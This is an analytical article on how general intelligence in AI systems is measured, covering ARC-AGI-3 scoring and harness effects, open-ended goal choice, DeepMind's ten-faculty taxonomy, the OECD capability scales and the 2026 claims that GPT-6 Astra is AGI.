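In a public game called ls20, the screen looks like a map of corridors seen from above. The player presses a key and a small block moves, which reveals both the controls and the thing they control. The block stops at certain colours, so those must be walls. A bar gets shorter with each move, which suggests a limited supply of energy. A small symbol appears in the corner of the screen, and a similar one, turned a different way, appears inside a box on the map. When the block touches a particular tile, the symbol in the corner rotates. The player may now guess that the two symbols have to match. After enough visits to the tile they do match, and the block enters the box. The level then ends, which is the first confirmation that the guess was right.

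Players are unlikely to finish a level by luck without this reasoning. Someone pressing keys at random would finish the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts, and the foundation's limit for levels in general was once in 10,000.

### Scoring by the number of moves

A player who eventually stumbles on the goal has inferred less than one who works it out quickly, so ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. The basic score for a completed level is

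$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *h* is the number of actions that the median successful human player took, and *a* is the number that the AI system took. Thinking is free, but every move counts, including those made only to see what happens. Restarting a level counts as an action too, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. A system that beats the human figure gets a little extra credit, up to a cap, and later levels carry more weight.

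Suppose a game has five levels, with weights of 1 to 5, and people need ten actions for each. A system takes ten actions on each of the first two levels, twenty on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 32%. A system that discovered the goal of every level but always took twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. A system can therefore infer many goals correctly and still score low.

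The foundation tested ten members of the public on each game and kept the game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that any one person solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

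### From 0.5% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. Those scores used the second-best human player as the standard. In the April version of the foundation's paper, which uses the median instead, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%.

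| 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March (as rescored) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game. The foundation keeps the 55 semi-private games off the web and uses them to test commercial models.

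Later models have stayed near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's results page lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% (October), Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% (November) and GPT-6.2 at 100% (November). Astra had already reached 99.9% with a different harness, so the gap between its 62.7% and these scores is not evidence of improvement.

Some of the early failure may have come from difficulty making sense of large grids rather than difficulty inferring goals. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports on five ARC-like games rewritten as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored well under 1% on the original benchmark, needed 29 steps per level on these, while people needed 47. The rewriting couldn't preserve all the spatial logic, so the text versions may also have been easier for other reasons.

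Some of the later success may come from practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and so could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game built on common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. One would expect these results from a model that has learned what players usually have to do in puzzle games, but they don't establish how Anthropic trained Opus 5.

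The results page also shows that a model can do well on an ordinary reasoning test and poorly in these games. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles, with worked examples that show what kind of answer is expected. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The squared penalty exaggerates the gap, and the games also require memory and exploration, but the model's puzzle score would still have been a very poor predictor of its performance in the games.

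### Whether the model or the system has the ability

Astra's two scores came from the same model playing the same games with different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

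The adapter gave Astra access to its own earlier thinking, which the human players had all along, but no hint about the goal of any game. TNW's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only partly right. If a woman playing ls20 forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her notes, she might well keep testing the same tile, but nobody would conclude that she was unable to infer goals.

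The better model and the better memory both mattered. OpenAI had made much the same changes for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and that model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra with the adapter scored far higher, on games that the foundation considers harder. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, and by that standard the system could infer the hidden goals. The 62.7% is still a useful measure of how well the model copes when it has to foresee what it will need and write it down.

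Other harnesses deserve less of this generosity. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games. Chollet made a similar distinction in a response to OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, and accepted general settings that any customer can use.

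Some cases fall in between, such as a harness that supplies a method of inquiry but no goals. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported 99% on the public games in July using unmodified Claude models, though they reran low-scoring games on a second model and kept the better result. A system that needs to be told to test its guesses has shown less ability than one that does so unprompted, even if their scores are the same.

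### Inferring a goal and choosing one

In all of these games, the designers decided in advance what counts as winning. A player who found the corridors of ls20 more interesting than the box, and spent the time mapping them completely, would score zero.

The foundation sometimes describes the games as testing more than this. Its paper lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities the games measure, and defines it as picking out interesting or desirable future states, guided partly by the agent's "intrinsic drive". When it announced a prize for the competition, ARC Prize (2026) said that the games reward the ability to "set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". Players do set themselves intermediate goals, such as reaching the tile that turns the symbol, but these are guesses about what the designers want, and they count only if they lead to a win. ARC Prize's September article on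 Astra describes the games' goals more exactly, as "closed-ended". In it, ARC Prize says that it is still exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation, and declines to call Astra AGI.

The human testers got a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. A few of them rushed through the session, dropping hard games to try a larger number of easy ones. The foundation thought they had misunderstood the payment scheme and left them out of its analysis. That was sensible because it wanted to know how efficiently people solve the games, but someone studying how people choose goals would have wanted to keep them in.

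### Replacing the answer key with an observer

A test of goal choice has no fixed goal to score against, so it needs another criterion for judging what a system produces. Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which calls a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable.

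Suppose an observer has seen the first *t* things that the system made and tries to predict number *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the size of the observer's error. The products are novel if, however far ahead the observer looks, some still later product is even harder to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{for some } T' > T$$

They are learnable if seeing more of them makes any given later one easier to predict:

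$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

A visitor who has seen ten pieces by a furniture maker might guess the twentieth with an error of 3 on some scale and the fiftieth with an error of 5, because the style keeps changing. After she has seen nineteen pieces, her error for the twentieth drops to 1. If later pieces remain harder to predict indefinitely, and seeing more pieces keeps improving her predictions, the furniture maker is open-ended to her. A factory that makes the same chair every day isn't open-ended to her, because she can soon predict each chair exactly. A radio playing static isn't either, because an hour of listening doesn't help her predict the next second.

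The definition gives a tester something to measure when there is no right answer. ARC-AGI-3 couldn't satisfy it, because each game ends once the player has finished the last level. But a system can meet the definition without choosing its own goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended because it kept producing moves that were new to experts and that they could learn from. Its designers gave it one goal, which was to win at Go. Biological evolution has been producing new forms for billions of years without choosing any goals. A furniture maker who works only on commission could also meet the definition, even though her clients choose everything she makes.

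A verdict of open-endedness therefore leaves one thing to check, which is where each new project came from.

### Agents with nothing to do

A more direct experiment is to give an agent tools and memory but no task. Stefan Szeider did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), running six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. The software fed each model's output back to it so that it kept going. Some agents set up projects and worked on them over many cycles. Others ran experiments on their own thinking, or wrote philosophy about their own nature. The behavior depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same kind of thing in all three runs.

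So agents without a task don't stop, but it's harder to say that they choose what to do. A model that turns to the same subject every time may be following a habit from its training, although a person who spends every free afternoon fishing may also be following a habit. Three runs per model are also too few to show how much a different wording of the opening message would have changed the results.

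In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), Asen Nachkov, Xi Wang and Luc Van Gool let an agent invent its own tasks, keep files between runs and use what it had learned. The agent could propose and complete tasks, but it tended to propose similar ones, and its behavior was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, the repetition counts against the agent because an observer would soon be able to predict the next task. The sensitivity to wording is a separate problem because it suggests that whoever wrote the prompt influenced the agent's choices.

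Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither compared the agents with people. They also provide little evidence about whether agents can revise a goal, as the child in the shed does when her raft won't hold together. An experimenter could test this by letting an agent settle on a project and then quietly making the project impossible or pointless, for example by giving the agent access to a finished version. An agent that chooses goals well would find something better to do with the materials.

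### Whether choosing goals is an ability

An obvious objection is that choosing goals and sticking to them are matters of character rather than ability. The psychologist Lee Cronbach separated tests of maximum performance, which measure what people can do when they try, from tests of typical performance, which measure what they usually do. IQ tests belong to the first kind and personality questionnaires to the second. A mathematician who would rather spend her life gardening hasn't lost any ability. On this view, a machine that waits for instructions is no less capable than one that starts its own projects, and many people would prefer the one that waits.

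McGrew, the architect of CHC theory and a co-author of the AGI definition, argued in *The Cognitive-Affective-Motivation Model of Learning* (2022) that school psychologists need to consider pupils' motivation and personality alongside their CHC abilities. He built on the work of Richard Snow, who used "aptitude" to mean everything that makes a person ready to learn in a given situation, not just cognitive ability. McGrew also borrowed the image of crossing the Rubicon from motivation research, where it describes the point at which a wish becomes a commitment. A pupil may have all the reasoning and memory that algebra requires but never commit to learning it.

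The model partly supports the objection, because McGrew kept motivation separate from the abilities in CHC theory. A definition of AGI limited to cognitive abilities can therefore leave motivation out without contradicting him. But he thought that abilities alone do not fully account for what a pupil will learn, and a pupil at least arrives with some interests, worries and ambitions, which we cannot assume of a machine.

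The objection also conflates wanting to choose a goal, which is a disposition, with choosing a good one, which is at least partly a skill. Even keen new doctoral students often pick trivial or hopeless research questions, and most improve with practice and advice. Because a system can try to choose a good goal and fail, a tester can measure this skill as maximum performance by asking for it. She could give systems and people the same unfamiliar data and a week to find a question worth a year's work, then have experts judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts would disagree about some of them, as they do about grant applications, so she would need several judges and many proposals.

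This test wouldn't show whether the system would ever look for a question without being asked, which is a matter of character. It also wouldn't be a pure test of goal choice, because the tester has set the larger goal of finding a good question. But people who choose a career or a research topic usually have a larger aim too, such as being useful or earning a living, and we still say they have made a choice.

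A tester can separate ability from inclination in persistence in a similar way. When a model abandons a project halfway, the tester can restore it to that point and tell it to continue. If it then finishes, it had the ability but lacked the inclination. If it abandons the project again despite the instruction, its ability to maintain a goal is impaired, and a capability score should reflect that even by the objector's own standard.

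## Two taxonomies that add the missing abilities

Goal setting earns no points on the AGI score sheet, but Google DeepMind's proposal for testing AI systems gives it its own entry. Burnell and colleagues put it under executive functions, next to planning and inhibition, and also include metacognition and controlling a body. They reviewed research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including brain imaging and studies of patients, and listed the abilities that seemed important for general intelligence. An ability could make the list without emerging as a factor in test scores. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also relied on experts' judgement, and two of its nine scales are for robots.

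Choosing abilities by judgement avoids the main weakness of factor analysis, which can't find an ability that nobody has tested or that everyone has. But factor analysis provides some evidence that two abilities are distinct, which a list made by judgement has to get from somewhere else.

### Forerunners from 2019 and 2023

José Hernández-Orallo, who had argued in *AI Evaluation* for testing abilities instead of tasks, published a list of fourteen abilities with the philosopher Karina Vold in 2019. They wanted to work out which parts of human thinking AI tools might extend, and they drew on research on humans, animals and AI. The list includes planning and acting, metacognition, self-control, navigation and sensorimotor interaction, which is using the senses to guide movement. Animal research probably helps to explain this breadth. Rats can't take vocabulary tests, so researchers study how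 they find their way through mazes, which makes navigation hard to overlook.

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rated systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "virtuoso" one would reach the 99th percentile. The tasks had to include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. Being able to do physical tasks would make a system more general, but was not required for AGI.

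Morris and two of her co-authors also worked on the 2026 proposal, which does include movement.

### Ten faculties

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, thoughts and actions, including movement |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills |
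| Memory | Keeping track of facts, events, skills and intentions |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Setting goals, planning, inhibiting habits, switching, resolving conflicts and working memory |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular domains, from mathematics to everyday physics |
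| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

Burnell and colleagues treat problem solving and social cognition as composites, because they draw on the other eight.

Carrying a cup of tea across a room involves at least two of these faculties. Keeping the cup steady is motor control, which is part of generation. Deciding to go around a table is part of problem solving, which includes reasoning about space and how objects behave. The split is deliberate, since generation is meant to cover how well a system carries out an action, not how well it chose the action. This split roughly matches the division between low-level control and embodied reasoning in robots.

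Burnell and colleagues define motor control in one line, as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, while they give hearing eleven entries, from detecting pitch to recognising a speaker. They note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they don't say whether it needs motor control. It's therefore unclear whether a chatbot without a body would fail that category or skip it.

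Metacognition gets much fuller coverage. Besides calibration, the entries include noticing one's own errors, judging how well one has learned something, and remembering where information came from.

Goal setting shares an entry with goal maintenance, although the two can fail separately. The man who drove to his office instead of the pharmacy failed to maintain a goal he already had, while the child in the shed has to come up with one. A system could maintain any goal a user gives it and never come up with a good one itself. Knowledge discovery, a related entry under problem solving, covers new hypotheses and experiments, but somebody may already have asked the scientific questions they address.

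### Comparing a system with people

Testers would give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give people the same tasks, and then plot where the system falls in the range of human scores. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private so that developers can't train on them, and want an independent party to check the tasks and the results. Some of the tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail those.

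Easy tasks are useful for showing that a system lacks an ability nearly everyone has. In the invented test of carrying a full cup, everyone scored between 98 and 100, so there was almost no variation for factor analysis to use. Comparing a robot directly with people would still reveal the missing ability, because a robot that drops the cup every time outperforms 0% of them.

For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). Participants would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. The system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

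Percentiles mislead when people barely differ. A robot that scored 97 on the cup test would be nearly as steady as a person, but it would outperform nobody and so get the same percentile as the robot that scored zero. A tester would need the raw scores to tell the two robots apart.

Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles but don't make any of them the threshold for AGI. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone.

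Most people wouldn't score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, about one person in eleven would. So a system could be as able as a typical adult overall and still have several "significant weaknesses", as the typical adult does.

A profile can also hide a missing ability inside a faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tasks, but the simplest method they mention is to aggregate the scores. Suppose that people typically score 70 out of 100 on each of the six executive functions. A system that scores 90 on five of them and zero on planning averages 75, so it would outscore the typical person on executive functions despite being unable to plan. The imaginary system with an AGI score of 97% had the same failure despite its high score.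 A more sophisticated statistical model won't help if it also reduces each faculty to one number.

### Speed, touch and inclination

The ten faculties don't cover every ability in CHC theory in detail. Burnell and colleagues say touch, smell and the perception of temperature are useful for cooking or manufacturing, but they don't break these senses down because it's unclear how much they matter for intelligent behaviour.

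Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty either. They accept that it is partly cognitive, but it also depends on hardware and network connections, so they recommend measuring it separately for tasks of every kind. Hendrycks and colleagues did the reverse, giving speed a full domain and leaving out motor skill on the grounds that it depends on actuators and sensors. Each group therefore includes one ability that depends on hardware and leaves another out, so hardware can't be the whole reason for either group's choice.

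Burnell and colleagues also leave propensities out of a system's cognitive profile, though they consider them critical for decisions about deployment. Propensities are what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Willingness to take risks is one example, and conscientiousness and initiative would presumably be others. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will finish a month's work unprompted would have to test for that separately.

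### What the competition produced

A taxonomy doesn't include tests of the abilities it lists, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests. Google DeepMind therefore ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, inviting the public to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, but not motor control. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced prizes totaling $200,000: $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each subject, and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

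One of the prizes for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a pair of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two designers, explains how they work. In the farm game, the player can gather resources each day or spend several days building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the target changes, and the player may have to abandon a half-built farm. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake and that "I must finish what I started", then kept building.

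Haiku had detected its error but failed to act on it, so its monitoring worked better than its control. A test that recorded only wins and losses would not have shown this.

The other game is a simplified Pokémon battle in which the player must discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept trying its other creatures to make sure. By the time it committed to a choice, around turn 13, the game had reversed the rules, and the model didn't explore again. Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial.

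The human baseline of five people is far smaller than DeepMind's own protocol requires. The farm game also ends as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, because running each game to the end cost too much. Models that switched correctly nearly always went on to win, so the shortcut probably changed few results. But the test now mostly measures whether a model changes its plan, and hardly measures whether it carries out the new one. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) also covers planning when it describes an executive-functions entry about scheduling shifts.

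For metacognition, the designers of Turn Bench considered a betting game, since a model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it acts. Suppose a right answer wins *W* dollars, a wrong one loses *L*, and declining to answer costs nothing. A player who wants to win as much as possible on average should answer when

$$pW - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{W+L}$$

where *p* is the chance that the answer is right. If a right answer wins $1 and a wrong one loses $4, a player should answer only when more than 80% sure. By varying the stakes, a tester can narrow down how sure the player is without ever asking.

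Inferring a player's confidence from its bets works only if the player is neither cautious nor reckless. GPT-4o was too cautious in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, so this method would underestimate its confidence. Bets therefore reflect caution as well as doubt, much as self-reports may reflect habits of speech as well as doubt.

According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one grand prize went to GAUGE, a metacognition test from a company called Eros GenAI. GAUGE tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article is promotional, so it is a weak source. It also reports complaints that an AI system had obviously written another winning entry, but these aren't evidence against GAUGE.

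*Prajna-Bench* (2026), another metacognition entry, tested seven models on 100 items, with three runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.58, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53, and Gemma-3-27B scored lowest at 0.30. The leaderboard has no human scores, so we can't tell whether 0.58 is near the top or bottom of the human range. The purpose of DeepMind's protocol was to place systems in that range.

### The OECD's nine scales

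The OECD (2025) spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and another 25 reviewed them. The indicators come from the same project for which Kyllonen had reviewed CHC theory, but they don't follow the theory closely. Three of the nine scales cover language, vision and social interaction. Four more cover problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The last two scales, for robots, are manipulation, which means handling objects, and robotic intelligence, which is more about how independently a robot can work in surroundings nobody has arranged for it.

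Each scale has five levels, with level 5 corresponding to full human ability. The OECD briefly describes what systems at each level can do accurately and consistently, and places the capabilities that are hardest for AI towards the top. On the manipulation scale, for example, a level 2 robot can handle objects of various shapes in controlled surroundings without much clutter.

Unlike percentiles, the levels are based on what AI researchers find difficult, so moving from level 3 to level 4 might take a year on one scale and twenty years on another. Level 3 in language can't be equated with level 3 in vision, so an average over the nine scales would mean very little.

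The OECD finalised its published ratings in November 2024. It rated language, creativity, vision, and the combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory at level 3. It rated the other five scales, including metacognition and both robot scales, at level 2. These ratings predate GPT-5 and the robot that folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, so they provide little information about the best systems of late 2026.

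The scales also combine abilities that a person can have separately. Metacognition and critical thinking share a single rating, even though someone can be excellent at finding flaws in other people's arguments and unable to see them in their own. Executive functions have no scale.

The OECD's list of indicators isn't quite settled. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists ten. The tenth, consciousness, isn't among the nine scales in the main report. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and expects that reaching a firm consensus will take more work with AI researchers and psychologists.

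The OECD has nevertheless begun to use the scales. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a later OECD paper that compares AI capabilities on the nine scales with the requirements of different occupations. Such a comparison can show that AI falls short of a job's stated requirements. Showing that a system that meets all of them could do the job would require trying the system in that job.

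### The price of choosing by judgement

The most visible drawback is that the abilities overlap, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge in their definitions. They list attentional control under attention but say that psychologists often consider it an executive function. They say nearly the same of metacognitive control. They also say that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of knowledge about the world, and that working memory combines memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

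Shallice and Burgess's patients illustrate this problem. Psychologists usually describe their lapses in the shopping street as failures of executive control. But Burnell and colleagues classify acting on an intention at the right moment, such as getting milk at the store, as prospective memory, which they list under memory. An AI system that behaved like the patients could lose marks for either faculty, depending on how the tester classified the task.

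One weakness can also look like several. A system that can't retain intermediate results will probably do badly at reasoning and problem solving as well as working memory, so its profile would show three weak faculties.

Nobody has shown that the ten faculties are separable in AI systems. Burnell and colleagues present them as a hypothesis about which capabilities matter, and call the taxonomy a starting point. Jewsbury and colleagues' reanalysis found that, even in people, the usual clinical tests of executive function fitted under existing CHC abilities. To find out whether the faculties are separable in machines, researchers would have to give many systems several tests of each faculty, then check whether tests of the same faculty correlate more closely than tests of different ones. This would again be factor analysis, but with tests that include abilities the old batteries left out.

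The overlap is a real nuisance for an engineer who wants to know what to fix, but it seems a fairly small problem for a definition of AGI. A redundant test wastes some time, which is better than omitting a test and letting a system pass without the ability. Overlapping entries would count some abilities twice in a weighted total, but neither DeepMind's profile nor the OECD's set of scales depends on a total.

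The lack of a proven link to real work is more serious. Burnell and colleagues say there are good theoretical reasons to expect one. A system that can't plan, for example, would probably struggle with long tasks. But they concede that researchers still have to demonstrate these relationships, and they advise testing any system directly on the work it will do. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, which describes Turn Bench, acknowledges that psychologists have decades of evidence connecting human test scores with success at work, but that there is little such evidence for language models. It says a good test should either closely resemble the real task or give stable results across many prompts and contexts, and that Turn Bench does neither.

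GPT-5 earned the planning point on the AGI score sheet but failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A new test of executive functions could be an equally poor guide to performance on such projects. Researchers could check by giving the test to a few dozen agents that had also attempted the freelance projects. If the scores predicted success better than general capability alone did, the case for including executive functions on the list would no longer rest only on judgement.

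### The five competences in three schemes

An entry in this table means only that the scheme includes the ability, and there may be no good test of it.

| Competence | CHC-based definition | DeepMind's framework | OECD's scales (rating of November 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor and embodied skill | Motor skill left out, apart from moving a pointer; embodied reasoning tested with pictures | Motor control under generation; reasoning about space and objects under problem solving | Manipulation (level 2) and robotic intelligence (level 2) |
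| Executive control | No line of its own; short tests such as card sorting and the Stroop test | A faculty of its own, though prospective memory comes under memory | No scale of its own |
| Metacognition | No line of its own; avoiding hallucination comes closest | A faculty of its own, covering knowledge, monitoring and control | Shares a scale with critical thinking (level 2) |
| Long-horizon planning and agency | Planning only, and the system doesn't have to carry out the plan | Planning under executive functions; carrying out plans under problem solving; real work left to separate tests | No scale of its own; problem solving (level 2) comes closest |
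| Open-ended goal pursuit | Nothing | Goal setting, in one entry with goal maintenance; the inclination to pursue goals left out | No scale of its own; creativity (level 3) comes closest |

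## The claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

In September 2026, two executives said that AGI had arrived, or very probably had, without using any of these three schemes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing that day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

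Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less guarded, writing on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* includes the full post, in which he also mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors used to train Astra and another 400,000 coming online. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

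Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. When reporters asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI's launch page doesn't call Astra AGI.

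Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and that how it does so, by changing its parameters or by writing notes, is a detail. One could build a test on that, but he gave no pass mark. He also said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

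### Astra and the published tests

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, tried to supply the missing standard. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. In the coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

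Astra itself had been tested on mathematics, science, software, computer use, office work and the ARC-AGI-3 games. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other proposed dimensions.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what OpenAI's other systems have done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The distinction matters for any list of abilities because a company could own five systems that each have one of the five competences without owning any system that has them all.

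More results might not have settled the argument, because definitions of AGI differ in what they count. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June paper, Aguilera Briones (2026) checks a typical claim that AGI has arrived against five kinds of definition. The claim is that current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance at chosen tasks could support it. Under economic definitions it remained undecided, because there was no evidence that the systems could replace workers broadly. The other three kinds, including the CHC-based definition, did not support it.

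These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025 and on one author's scoring. Some of that evidence is out of date. The negative verdicts were based partly on a 2025 ARC competition in which the best entry solved only 24% of the puzzles, and Astra has since scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. But even with Astra, someone who chooses the tasks after seeing the results can nearly always find a set on which the system beats people.

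### A score on the CHC-based definition

To give Astra an AGI score, a grader would have to score every item on the sheet, and Astra's published results would help with only some of them. Astra scored about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, so it seems very likely to get full marks for mathematics. Its success in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that it could also work out a card-sorting rule and stop using it when the rule changes.

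Other results are less useful than they look. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but it had tools, and the hallucination test is meant to show what a system knows without them. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, but it took about 40 minutes per task, and the pointer item on the score sheet depends on speed. None of these benchmarks tests whether Astra would still follow a preference it had learned a week earlier.

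The memory tests would also raise the question that Brockman dismissed as a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that keeping everything in a very large working memory can hide a system's lack of long-term memory. Two graders could differ by up to ten points, the weight of the whole memory-storage domain, if one gave Astra full credit for notes it had written to itself and the other gave it none.

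A score of 100% would cover only part of the five competences, namely executive control in short tests, planning on paper, reasoning about pictures of physical scenes and, indirectly, metacognition.

Another gap concerns whether a system must start work on its own. One of Aguilera Briones's criteria is whether a definition specifies the role of autonomy clearly enough for a judge to apply it, and he gives the CHC-based definition only a middling mark. He argues that its psychometric structure implies that it excludes autonomous agency, but that it doesn't specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

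Suppose an engineer sets up every test and tells Astra when to begin. One grader might certify the result, since people take IQ tests much the same way. Another might object that the definition's standard is a well-educated adult, who doesn't need someone to tell her to start work each day. The first reading seems more natural, because nearly every test item is a question or an instruction. Stating in the definition that someone else may set up and start the tests would make it clear that a score of 100% isn't evidence that a system can act by itself.

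### A profile on DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI, but one possible standard is beating the human median on all ten faculties. ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the evidence for comparing Astra with people, because people played the same games. Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7% fewer on average. These results are more impressive than they may seem because the comparison leaves out people who never finished the level.

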